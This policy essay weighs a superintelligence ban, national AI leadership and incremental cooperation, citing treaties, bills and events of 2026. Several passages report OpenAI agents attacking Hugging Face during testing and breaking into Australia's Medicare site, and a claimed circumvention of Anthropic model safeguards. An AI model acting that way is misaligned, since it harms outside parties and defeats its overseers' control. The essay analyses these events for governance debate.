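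Advocates cite nuclear non-proliferation more than any other precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, nuclear-armed members may not pass on their weapons and the other members may not acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities to check that civilian material stays in civilian use. Miotti observes that people once thought this kind of cooperation unrealistic too, and that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But the first 25 of those years came before the treaty took effect, and fear of retaliation may explain much of the restraint.

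The treaty's record on the spread of weapons is a fairer test. It has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. The world has so far survived these failures, whereas Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a massive nuclear war.

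The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also easier for the great powers to accept because it let five of them keep their arsenals, while a ban on superintelligence would require the two leading AI powers to give up their own programmes. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium, which have few civilian uses. AI chips are in everyday commercial use, and anyone who steals a trained model can copy it.

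The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is closer in form because it bans an entire class of weapon for every member. They may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for hostile purposes. But the convention has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a vast secret weapons programme. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Negotiators later worked for years on an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001.

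That history supports the advocates' insistence on verification, but it also suggests verification may be hard to get. A weapon's military value also affects whether a state will give it up. President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, when the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. By contrast, neither the American nor the Chinese government regards advanced AI as a weapon it could easily do without.

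Human cloning is an example of a technology that governments restricted before it arrived. Many countries forbid scientists to create a cloned baby, and a 1998 Council of Europe protocol binds the states that have ratified it. There is no worldwide treaty, though governments tried to negotiate one at the United Nations. They could not agree whether it should also forbid cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. No international body checks compliance, so enforcement falls to national regulators and courts.

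Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists, so the restraint on human cloning appears to have held. Countries gave up little by holding back, because cloning often fails in animals and harms many of those that survive to birth, and no government expected cloned children to make it richer or safer. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and a ban on superintelligence would have to overcome the incentives behind that investment.

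Scher and colleagues cite an international protocol on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently as another example of early prohibition. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer such weapons but does not stop anyone from testing them or making one by accident. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent both.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a bill to enact the ban that campaigners had demanded. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent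 AI* (2026).

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's office, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would have included AGI. By 23 September they had replaced this with AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity. The new wording is narrower, but a system only slightly better than people at most tasks could still meet it. Miotti, by contrast, uses "superintelligence" for AI "vastly more capable than humans".

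The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the institute's threshold. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that companies could not train or modify such systems during the pause, or release any not already released. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies building advanced AI would then need a federal charter and approval before releasing a model. The bill would also ban systems with certain dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, helping to design biological weapons or improving themselves without human input. Casar told reporters that people would not have ChatGPT taken away.

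People who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders modelled on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology to be destroyed.

The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls to prevent its development abroad. But the American pause would not depend on other countries joining. If they did not join, and the institute's estimate is right, the United States could lose its lead within about six months. Miotti also wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home while it seeks an international agreement, so a domestic law could be a first step towards a treaty.

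Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. In one poll, 68 percent of likely voters supported the plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* and The Standard reported that the bill was still in committee in both chambers in early November.

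Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original backers in the House, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might not keep control of superintelligence. Ansari shared it and wrote that action "can't wait until 2027", VOA reported. The new majority takes office only in January 2027, so this would have required the outgoing Republican majority to act.

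Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Many of them may prefer something weaker than a ban. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was revising a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would subject AI companies to independent audits. Trump could veto a ban, and if every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him.

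## The case for national leadership

At the Irish Open golf tournament on 13 September 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2026), he answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead. A president with that view has little reason to sign a bill like Sanders's.

Supporters of national leadership often agree with campaigners for a ban that AI could upset the balance of power between states, but they conclude that their own country should lead in developing it.

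### The argument in its strongest form

This argument depends most on how much the leading country would gain, and some of the clearest descriptions of that gain come from opponents of a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, argue that a country with sole possession of superintelligence could speed up all its later military research. It might learn to find an enemy's nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles, and so escape the threat of retaliation that restrains nuclear powers.

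A short lead in AI could become a long one if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a company builds an AI that does first-rate AI research 100 times as fast as a person, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of development into a year. A rival that started a few months behind might never catch up. This depends on AI research continuing to yield large improvements at that speed, which nobody has shown.

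Leadership could also let a country set the standards that others follow. A country that supplies the models and chips can decide which safeguards they contain and who may buy them. In its 2025 AI plan, the White House proposed spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards abroad while countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. But the European Union has gained such influence without leading in AI, by writing rules that foreign companies follow in order to sell there.

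Supporters also argue that no one could check whether a rival was holding back. Hendrycks and his co-authors share this doubt about a voluntary halt. Armed forces want many of the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The objection is strongest for research on algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a large data centre.

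The last step in the argument is that a rival's victory would be worse than the risks of haste. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By contrast, they recount that Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist, thought no one should accept more than a three-in-a-million risk of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere, which is more than 30,000 times lower than 10 percent.

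A supporter of national leadership can reply that if China would build the same system just as carelessly, an American halt would leave the world in about as much danger and give China the advantage. This is probably the best argument for the position, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that China would continue at the same pace whatever the United States did. If Chinese leaders are speeding up because they fear American progress, racing makes the danger worse for both countries. The second is that the winner could control what it built, since otherwise it would gain nothing by finishing first. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that losing control would be the likely result if people let AI systems conduct AI research at full speed.

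### Why belief in AGI can make agreement harder

A government that came to believe in AGI might become less willing to cooperate. If a state cheats on an agreement about an ordinary technology, the others lose some sales or military advantage, and they can usually recover. But if AGI would bring lasting dominance, one successful violation could be decisive. A government that believed this would want almost perfect verification before signing. It would also expect its rival to be more tempted to cheat, and might be more tempted itself.

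Belief that AGI is near makes agreement harder, because the two sides would have less time to negotiate and test an inspection system. A government that regards AI as a useful but ordinary technology can sign a weak agreement more easily, since it expects to lose little if the agreement fails.

Fear of losing control of AGI discourages countries from racing to build it, as campaigners for a ban argue. But officials who come to believe in AGI may not share that fear, and they may decide to race if they think their own country could control it.

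### What American documents say about AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, openly made the case for racing to AGI. The first recommendation in its annual report of 19 November 2024 was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to MeriTalk. This very demanding definition is close to what many researchers call superintelligence.

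Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners and an adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The physicist Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race". They disagreed mainly about control, because Helberg's argument holds only if a country can use the technology it acquires.

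Axios (2025) reported that outcompeting China had wide support in both parties, and that neither the Trump administration nor Congress planned much AI regulation. But the commission could only recommend the programme, and support for competing with China does not imply support for a state project to build AGI.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) stated the administration's aim more broadly. It opens with a statement from Trump that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the plan a "roadmap to victory" in the AI race. Trump and his advisers wrote about AI and technology in general rather than AGI, so an official could support their aim for economic and military reasons while sharing Sacks's doubts about a rapid leap to AGI.

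In November 2025 Trump signed the Genesis Mission order, in which he compared the task ahead to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The comparison recalls the commission's proposal, but Trump described a race for global technological dominance, not for AGI.

At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump again spoke about AI as a whole, using its new American name. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and promised not to stifle something that might be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026), which printed long passages of the speech. He did allow for some control at home, saying that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely and that law enforcement agencies could "rein things in" if necessary. Rubio has similarly argued that the country must not fall behind but should keep the ability to intervene, according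 to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

Of these four texts, only the commission's report makes AGI the goal, and its members were advisers. The administration has adopted the language of a race without taking a position on whether AGI is near. This makes its policy harder for treaty advocates to change, because the economic and military reasons for it would remain even if evidence showed that AGI is further away than people think.

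Trump's rejection of international control also predates the AI incidents of summer 2026. In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, a statement the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* recounted with approval. The incidents may have increased pressure on the administration, but its position did not change. On the day of Trump's speech, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reported that he also said Cold War rivals had learned to manage shared dangers. That precedent is awkward for supporters of national leadership, since the United States negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union while still competing with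 it.

### The June 2026 restriction on foreign access

Three months before his speech, Trump's administration had restricted an American company's models because it feared what foreigners might do with them. On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would have to disable both models for all customers to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice.

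The Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models after another company claimed to have found a way around their safeguards. Officials had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it declined, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), which cited Axios. The concern was that people could use the models to find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

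The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also allow the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

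Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had told companies for years that using software remotely did not count as exporting it, and Congress was still considering a bill that would give officials power over remote access. The second ground concerned particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

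The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, the Washington Examiner reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

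The episode is evidence that a government can reject international control and still impose its own. The administration used a power it could exercise without waiting for other governments or, in this case, other American departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review. He added that AI companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for releasing models, according to S&P Global (2026).

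The directive is weaker evidence that officials feared AGI. They were worried about hacking with an existing model, and they restricted who could use it without telling Anthropic to stop developing better ones. The company's poor relations with the administration may also have played a part. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Department of War had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some to suspect that the government was singling it out. But Mayer Brown reports that a second developer limited the release of its new models in June at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company affected.

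### Why a bid for monopoly could invite sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors support national strength. They want the United States to make more advanced chips at home, build military drones and keep AI chips away from terrorists. But they oppose a bid for monopoly, because rivals would have good reason to sabotage it before it succeeded.

One argument is that the leading country's AI project would endanger its rivals whether it went well or badly. If the country lost control of its AI, everyone could suffer. If it kept control, it could dominate its rivals. A rival that expected either result would have little to lose by interfering, and could do so without matching the leader's AI.

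A rival state could begin by spying on another country's AI project. Then hackers or bribed employees could corrupt the training data or quietly damage the model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, the rival could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI states.

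They apply this argument to the commission's proposal. They picture a Manhattan Project for superintelligence as a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites, where many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They expect China to act before the project was finished. Putting the computers underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

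Supporters of national leadership can point to history in reply. The United States built the atomic bomb first and was the only country to have it until 1949. The Soviet Union stole secrets from the project but did not stop it. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves mention, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but they did not do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States that feel threatened by a rival's new weapon have often put up with it, partly because an attack could start a war.

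Supporters can also question whether sabotage would work for long. Engineers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme without ending it. Bombing would do more lasting damage, but an attack on American soil would risk war with a nuclear power, so the United States might not believe the threat. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that quieter methods would probably be enough. They may be right if a rival can repeat such attacks without the defenders learning to stop them.

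It may also be hard for a rival to tell when to act. According to the paper itself, private companies were already running several projects in 2025 that aimed to build superintelligence eventually. These projects are spread across many sites and look much like ordinary commercial development from outside. The objection is therefore stronger against a single government compound than against the administration's policy of helping private companies to lead. But this uncertainty is also dangerous, because a government that can't tell how close its rival is might attack in response to a false alarm.

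These replies weaken the prediction that sabotage would stop a country from gaining a monopoly, but they do much less to show that trying for one would be safe, since even a failed attack could lead to a wider conflict. The deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose would also need some cooperation. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, to allow rivals some view of their data centres, and to place those centres far from cities. They suggest that states could also agree not to fortify the centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. A government that wanted to avoid sabotage might therefore need to accept more international commitments than supporters of national leadership usually favour.

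### Whether other governments argue in the same way

Other governments compete in AI, but few openly argue that one country should dominate it. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that no single country should dominate AI and called for international cooperation, Gulf News reported. China had an obvious interest in saying this while the United States was ahead, and the statement does not commit China to slowing its own development.

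Most governments could not realistically expect to build the most powerful AI first, and several have instead asked for common rules. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies shortly before Trump spoke at the UN. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore supported the Finnish–Norwegian call, according to The Indian Express.

In these countries, the nearest equivalent to the American argument is a wish not to depend on someone else's AI. British peers expressed it in 2024 when they warned about relying on foreign companies, and Macron did so in 2026 when he proposed a shared open-source model. The June restriction supports their concern, because a decision in Washington cut off users in allied countries along with everyone else, and allied governments had no say.

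## The case that AGI is the wrong target

Campaigners for a ban and supporters of national leadership both treat AGI or superintelligence as a definite thing that states could ban or race to build. A third group, which includes some security officials, thinks governments should aim at something else. Some researchers consider "AGI" too vague a term to guide science or law. Critics of the AI industry argue that talk of AGI helps companies and distracts from harm that AI already does. Many governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America worry less about superintelligence than about being shut out of a technology their economies need.

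### A term with many definitions

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term "AGI" creates an "illusion of consensus", because people who use it assume they want the same thing. The definitions quoted in the paper have little in common. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The researcher François Chollet defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns skills that nobody trained it for. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine can enter an average American home and make a cup of coffee. A program that did most office work better than people would come close to OpenAI's definition, but it would fail Wozniak's test without a robot's body.

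Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that a better definition of AGI would help. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they find a flaw in each common kind of definition. Definitions based on economic effects depend on how widely people adopt a system, so nobody could apply them before its release. Definitions based on humanlike understanding are hard to test because researchers cannot observe understanding directly. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to build systems that pass the test without being useful.

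Chollet's own benchmark, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, illustrates how a high test score can fail to settle whether AGI exists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues described the benchmark as unsolved in January 2025. ARC Prize, which runs it, has since verified scores of about 98 percent, but people still disagree.

OpenAI and Microsoft once gave AGI legal force in an agreement. OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring that it had achieved AGI. Press reports in December 2024 suggested that the companies had privately defined AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In April 2026 they replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032, according to *Why there is no AGI*, from natlikethat's personal newsletter. If these accounts are right, two companies with good lawyers and a lot of money at stake chose a profit figure over a description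 of AGI, and later chose a fixed date instead.

The best reply is that law often depends on contested words. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that people disagree about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean, and that this can be healthy. They also concede that someone may find a better account of AGI, though they think the word's cultural associations would still encourage hype. That worry matters less in a statute, which can give the term its own definition for courts to apply. Lawmakers can also avoid the word. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner (2026) recommends that people who expect AI to bring a sudden change name the milestone they have in mind, such as the full automation of AI research.

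### How legal texts draw the line

The European Union has made rules about loss of control without defining AGI. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning broadly that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble includes among these risks the "issues of control" that governments had named at Bletchley Park.

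The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 does mention AGI. It requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to study technologies that could lead to AGI and assess what rivals are doing. No company has to do anything differently if its model qualifies as AGI, so the vague term does little harm in this act.

A ban needs a much firmer boundary, since people could go to prison for crossing it. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a ban based on abilities with a pause on systems trained using at least 10²⁵ operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets its main limit at 10²⁴.

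Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train one of the world's most advanced models. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a rival could train an equally capable model a year later with a third as many, or about 7 × 10²⁴.

| Text | The original model, 2 × 10²⁵ operations | The equally capable model, about 7 × 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Strictest rules presumed to apply | Below the presumption; covered if its abilities still match the most advanced models, which someone has to establish |
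| US defence act | No duties | No duties |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Paused, and banned if it has a forbidden ability | Escapes the pause; banned only if it has a forbidden ability |
| Draft treaty | Prohibited, unless exempted | Prohibited, unless exempted |

The draft treaty catches the second model only because its limit is so low. After two more years at the same rate, a developer would need about 7 × 10²³ operations, which the treaty would allow with the inspectors' consent.

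The European Commission can also place the second model in the stricter class on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and it can change the threshold as training methods improve. The criteria include how autonomously a model can act and which tools it can use. But officials must first notice the model. The EU also measures abilities against the most advanced models of the day, so a model might drop out of the class as others overtake it, even if it could still help someone attack a hospital.

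The Act can also miss accidents involving models it covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies key limits in the duty to report and recommends that regulators interpret that duty in light of the Act's purpose, so that incidents like the OpenAI agents' attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 are reported.

Binding rules should avoid the word "AGI" because it is vague, but that is not a good reason to have no rules. Choosing what the rules should measure instead is harder. A limit on computing power is easy to check but goes out of date, while a test of abilities lasts longer but depends on measurements that experts dispute.

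### Who gains from talk of AGI

Companies have strong reasons to claim that AGI is near. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that such claims may support a company's valuation and help it attract customers and staff. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that interested parties attach hopes or fears to AGI in ways that support their calls for more power and resources.

*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) applies this criticism to the events of September 2026. On the day Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", heads of large AI companies signed a White House agreement on how to control their models. The agreement recommends internal safeguards and outside auditors, who would report to a committee of each company's board. No public authority would receive the reports or be able to impose penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also been meeting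 since July to create their own standards body, which would decide how companies report incidents.

Görgen considers AI companies poor candidates for that job. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. He also notes that Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 pages of its share prospectus to risks, including existential ones, while seeking a valuation above $2 trillion.

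A warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true, so the companies' motives do not settle how dangerous AI is. Many people with nothing to sell have given the same warning. Görgen's complaint is about who has authority over the companies, and much of his evidence is about AI agents getting out of control. His argument supports public regulation with penalties, which most advocates of a global response also want.

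### Whether fear of extinction hides present harms

In 2023 a Nature editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", called for serious discussion of actual risks, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and argued that "fearmongering" about extinction got in the way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied that people could care about both kinds of risk and about the connections between them.

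The editorial's argument depends on a causal chain, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates into steps. For example, talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, and the hype would then have to make people neglect present harms. The first step is doubtful because the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear.

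Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI changes what people worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

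The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single theme, which was AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

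Headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But people did not become less worried about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, and a smaller rise in the third was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

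In the second experiment, participants who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This pointed towards distraction, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, those who read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The evidence against distraction is therefore fairly strong for ordinary readers, at least immediately after they see a few headlines.

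The experiments provide much less evidence about governments. A participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas a minister has a limited budget and a parliament has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not settle how institutions set agendas, fund research and direct regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

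Governments' actions give that argument only limited support. The EU's AI Act covers both the most advanced models and present uses, such as software that screens job applicants. If talk of catastrophe had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have gained attention when summit declarations stopped mentioning catastrophe in 2025. In Britain and France, attention seems to have shifted mainly to economic growth instead. Many things changed that year, so this is a rough test, but it suggests that economic growth draws more attention away from present harms than fear of extinction does.

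### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more fundamental objection, which would apply even if nobody exaggerated. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. AI seems to be following this pattern. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

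In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. If AI spreads slowly, AGI will not transform the world on the day a company announces it, and governments will have time to respond to its effects.

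In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading could leave the world less safe. They point out that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. Governments would have to impose ever stricter controls, perhaps on which models and research people could publish, and one cheaper training method could still defeat them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, for example by helping hospitals, schools and power companies find weaknesses in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

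They concede that although slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or factory to reorganise. They accept that new models could give attackers an advantage for a time, and that temporary limits on access might help. They also admit that resilience would require many public bodies to work together, which the American government does badly.

Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes, so companies cannot use it as a general defence against regulation. Other critics reject the comparison with past technologies. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that this does not mean AI will continue to behave like earlier inventions.

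The incidents of 2026 are a more direct challenge to this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks come mainly from its deployment rather than its development. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had deployed them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected commercial incentives to discourage companies from using AI without proper oversight. According to Görgen, who cites the New York Times, OpenAI employees had warned managers months earlier that nobody was monitoring the tests adequately, and were told that the tests had to keep up with the release schedule.

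Observers disagree about what the attack means. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats it as documented evidence of patterns that could lead to loss of control. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* predicts that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. A commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), uses "normal accident" in its sociological sense, meaning a failure that is to be expected in a complex system. The label is not very reassuring because it implies that such accidents will continue.

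None of this proves that AGI is close. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor listed recent work in *At a glance* under the heading that AI agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on two case studies whose evidence they describe as early. Earlier, in *AGI is not a milestone*, they accepted that a more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, could plausibly meet some definitions of AGI without any scientific breakthrough. By those definitions, at least, the claim that AGI is too remote to plan for is harder to defend than it was in 2018.

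The claim also matters less than it seems to. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those contacted. Of these, 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19 percent must have agreed with both, which is consistent because an AI agent can do serious damage without matching people at most tasks.

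### Access and development first

For many governments, the urgent danger is being left without AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. In April, African governments meeting in Kigali called for a $60 billion fund to develop AI on the continent. In July, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for the very rich. India organised its own summit around similar priorities in 2026.

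These leaders objected to an agenda that wealthier countries had set, but they did not say that AGI was impossible. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven major international initiatives on AI governance and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none. Görgen makes the same complaint about 2026, when the companies and the White House decided, without the rest of the world, who would oversee the most advanced models.

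A ban on superintelligence could make this inequality permanent. Under the draft treaty, retraining an existing model extensively for a country's own languages might exceed the limit, and the government would need American and Chinese agreement to change the rules. Tighter controls on downloadable models would also hurt countries that cannot afford to build their own.

Supporters of global limits can answer that AI can harm poorer countries whether or not they build it. Australia did not help develop the agent that entered its health portal, and a country with fewer security specialists would have found a similar intrusion harder to handle. Kenya's support for the Finnish–Norwegian call shows that a government can want both development and oversight.

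An agreement could also combine limits on AI with access to it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members help with civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons, although many developing countries have complained that the help fell short. An AI agreement could offer computing power, trained staff and access to approved models on similar terms. Otherwise, governments with few advanced models of their own would be accepting restrictions mainly because of dangers created elsewhere.

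## The case for cooperation in limited steps

Governments disagree about whether AGI is near and about who should have access to the best models. Advocates of limited steps think states can start working together anyway. They want governments to agree now on a scientific account of the risks, independent tests before companies release a model, reports of serious incidents, and human control of AI systems. States could decide later whether to limit or ban anything.

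### Why advocates would start now

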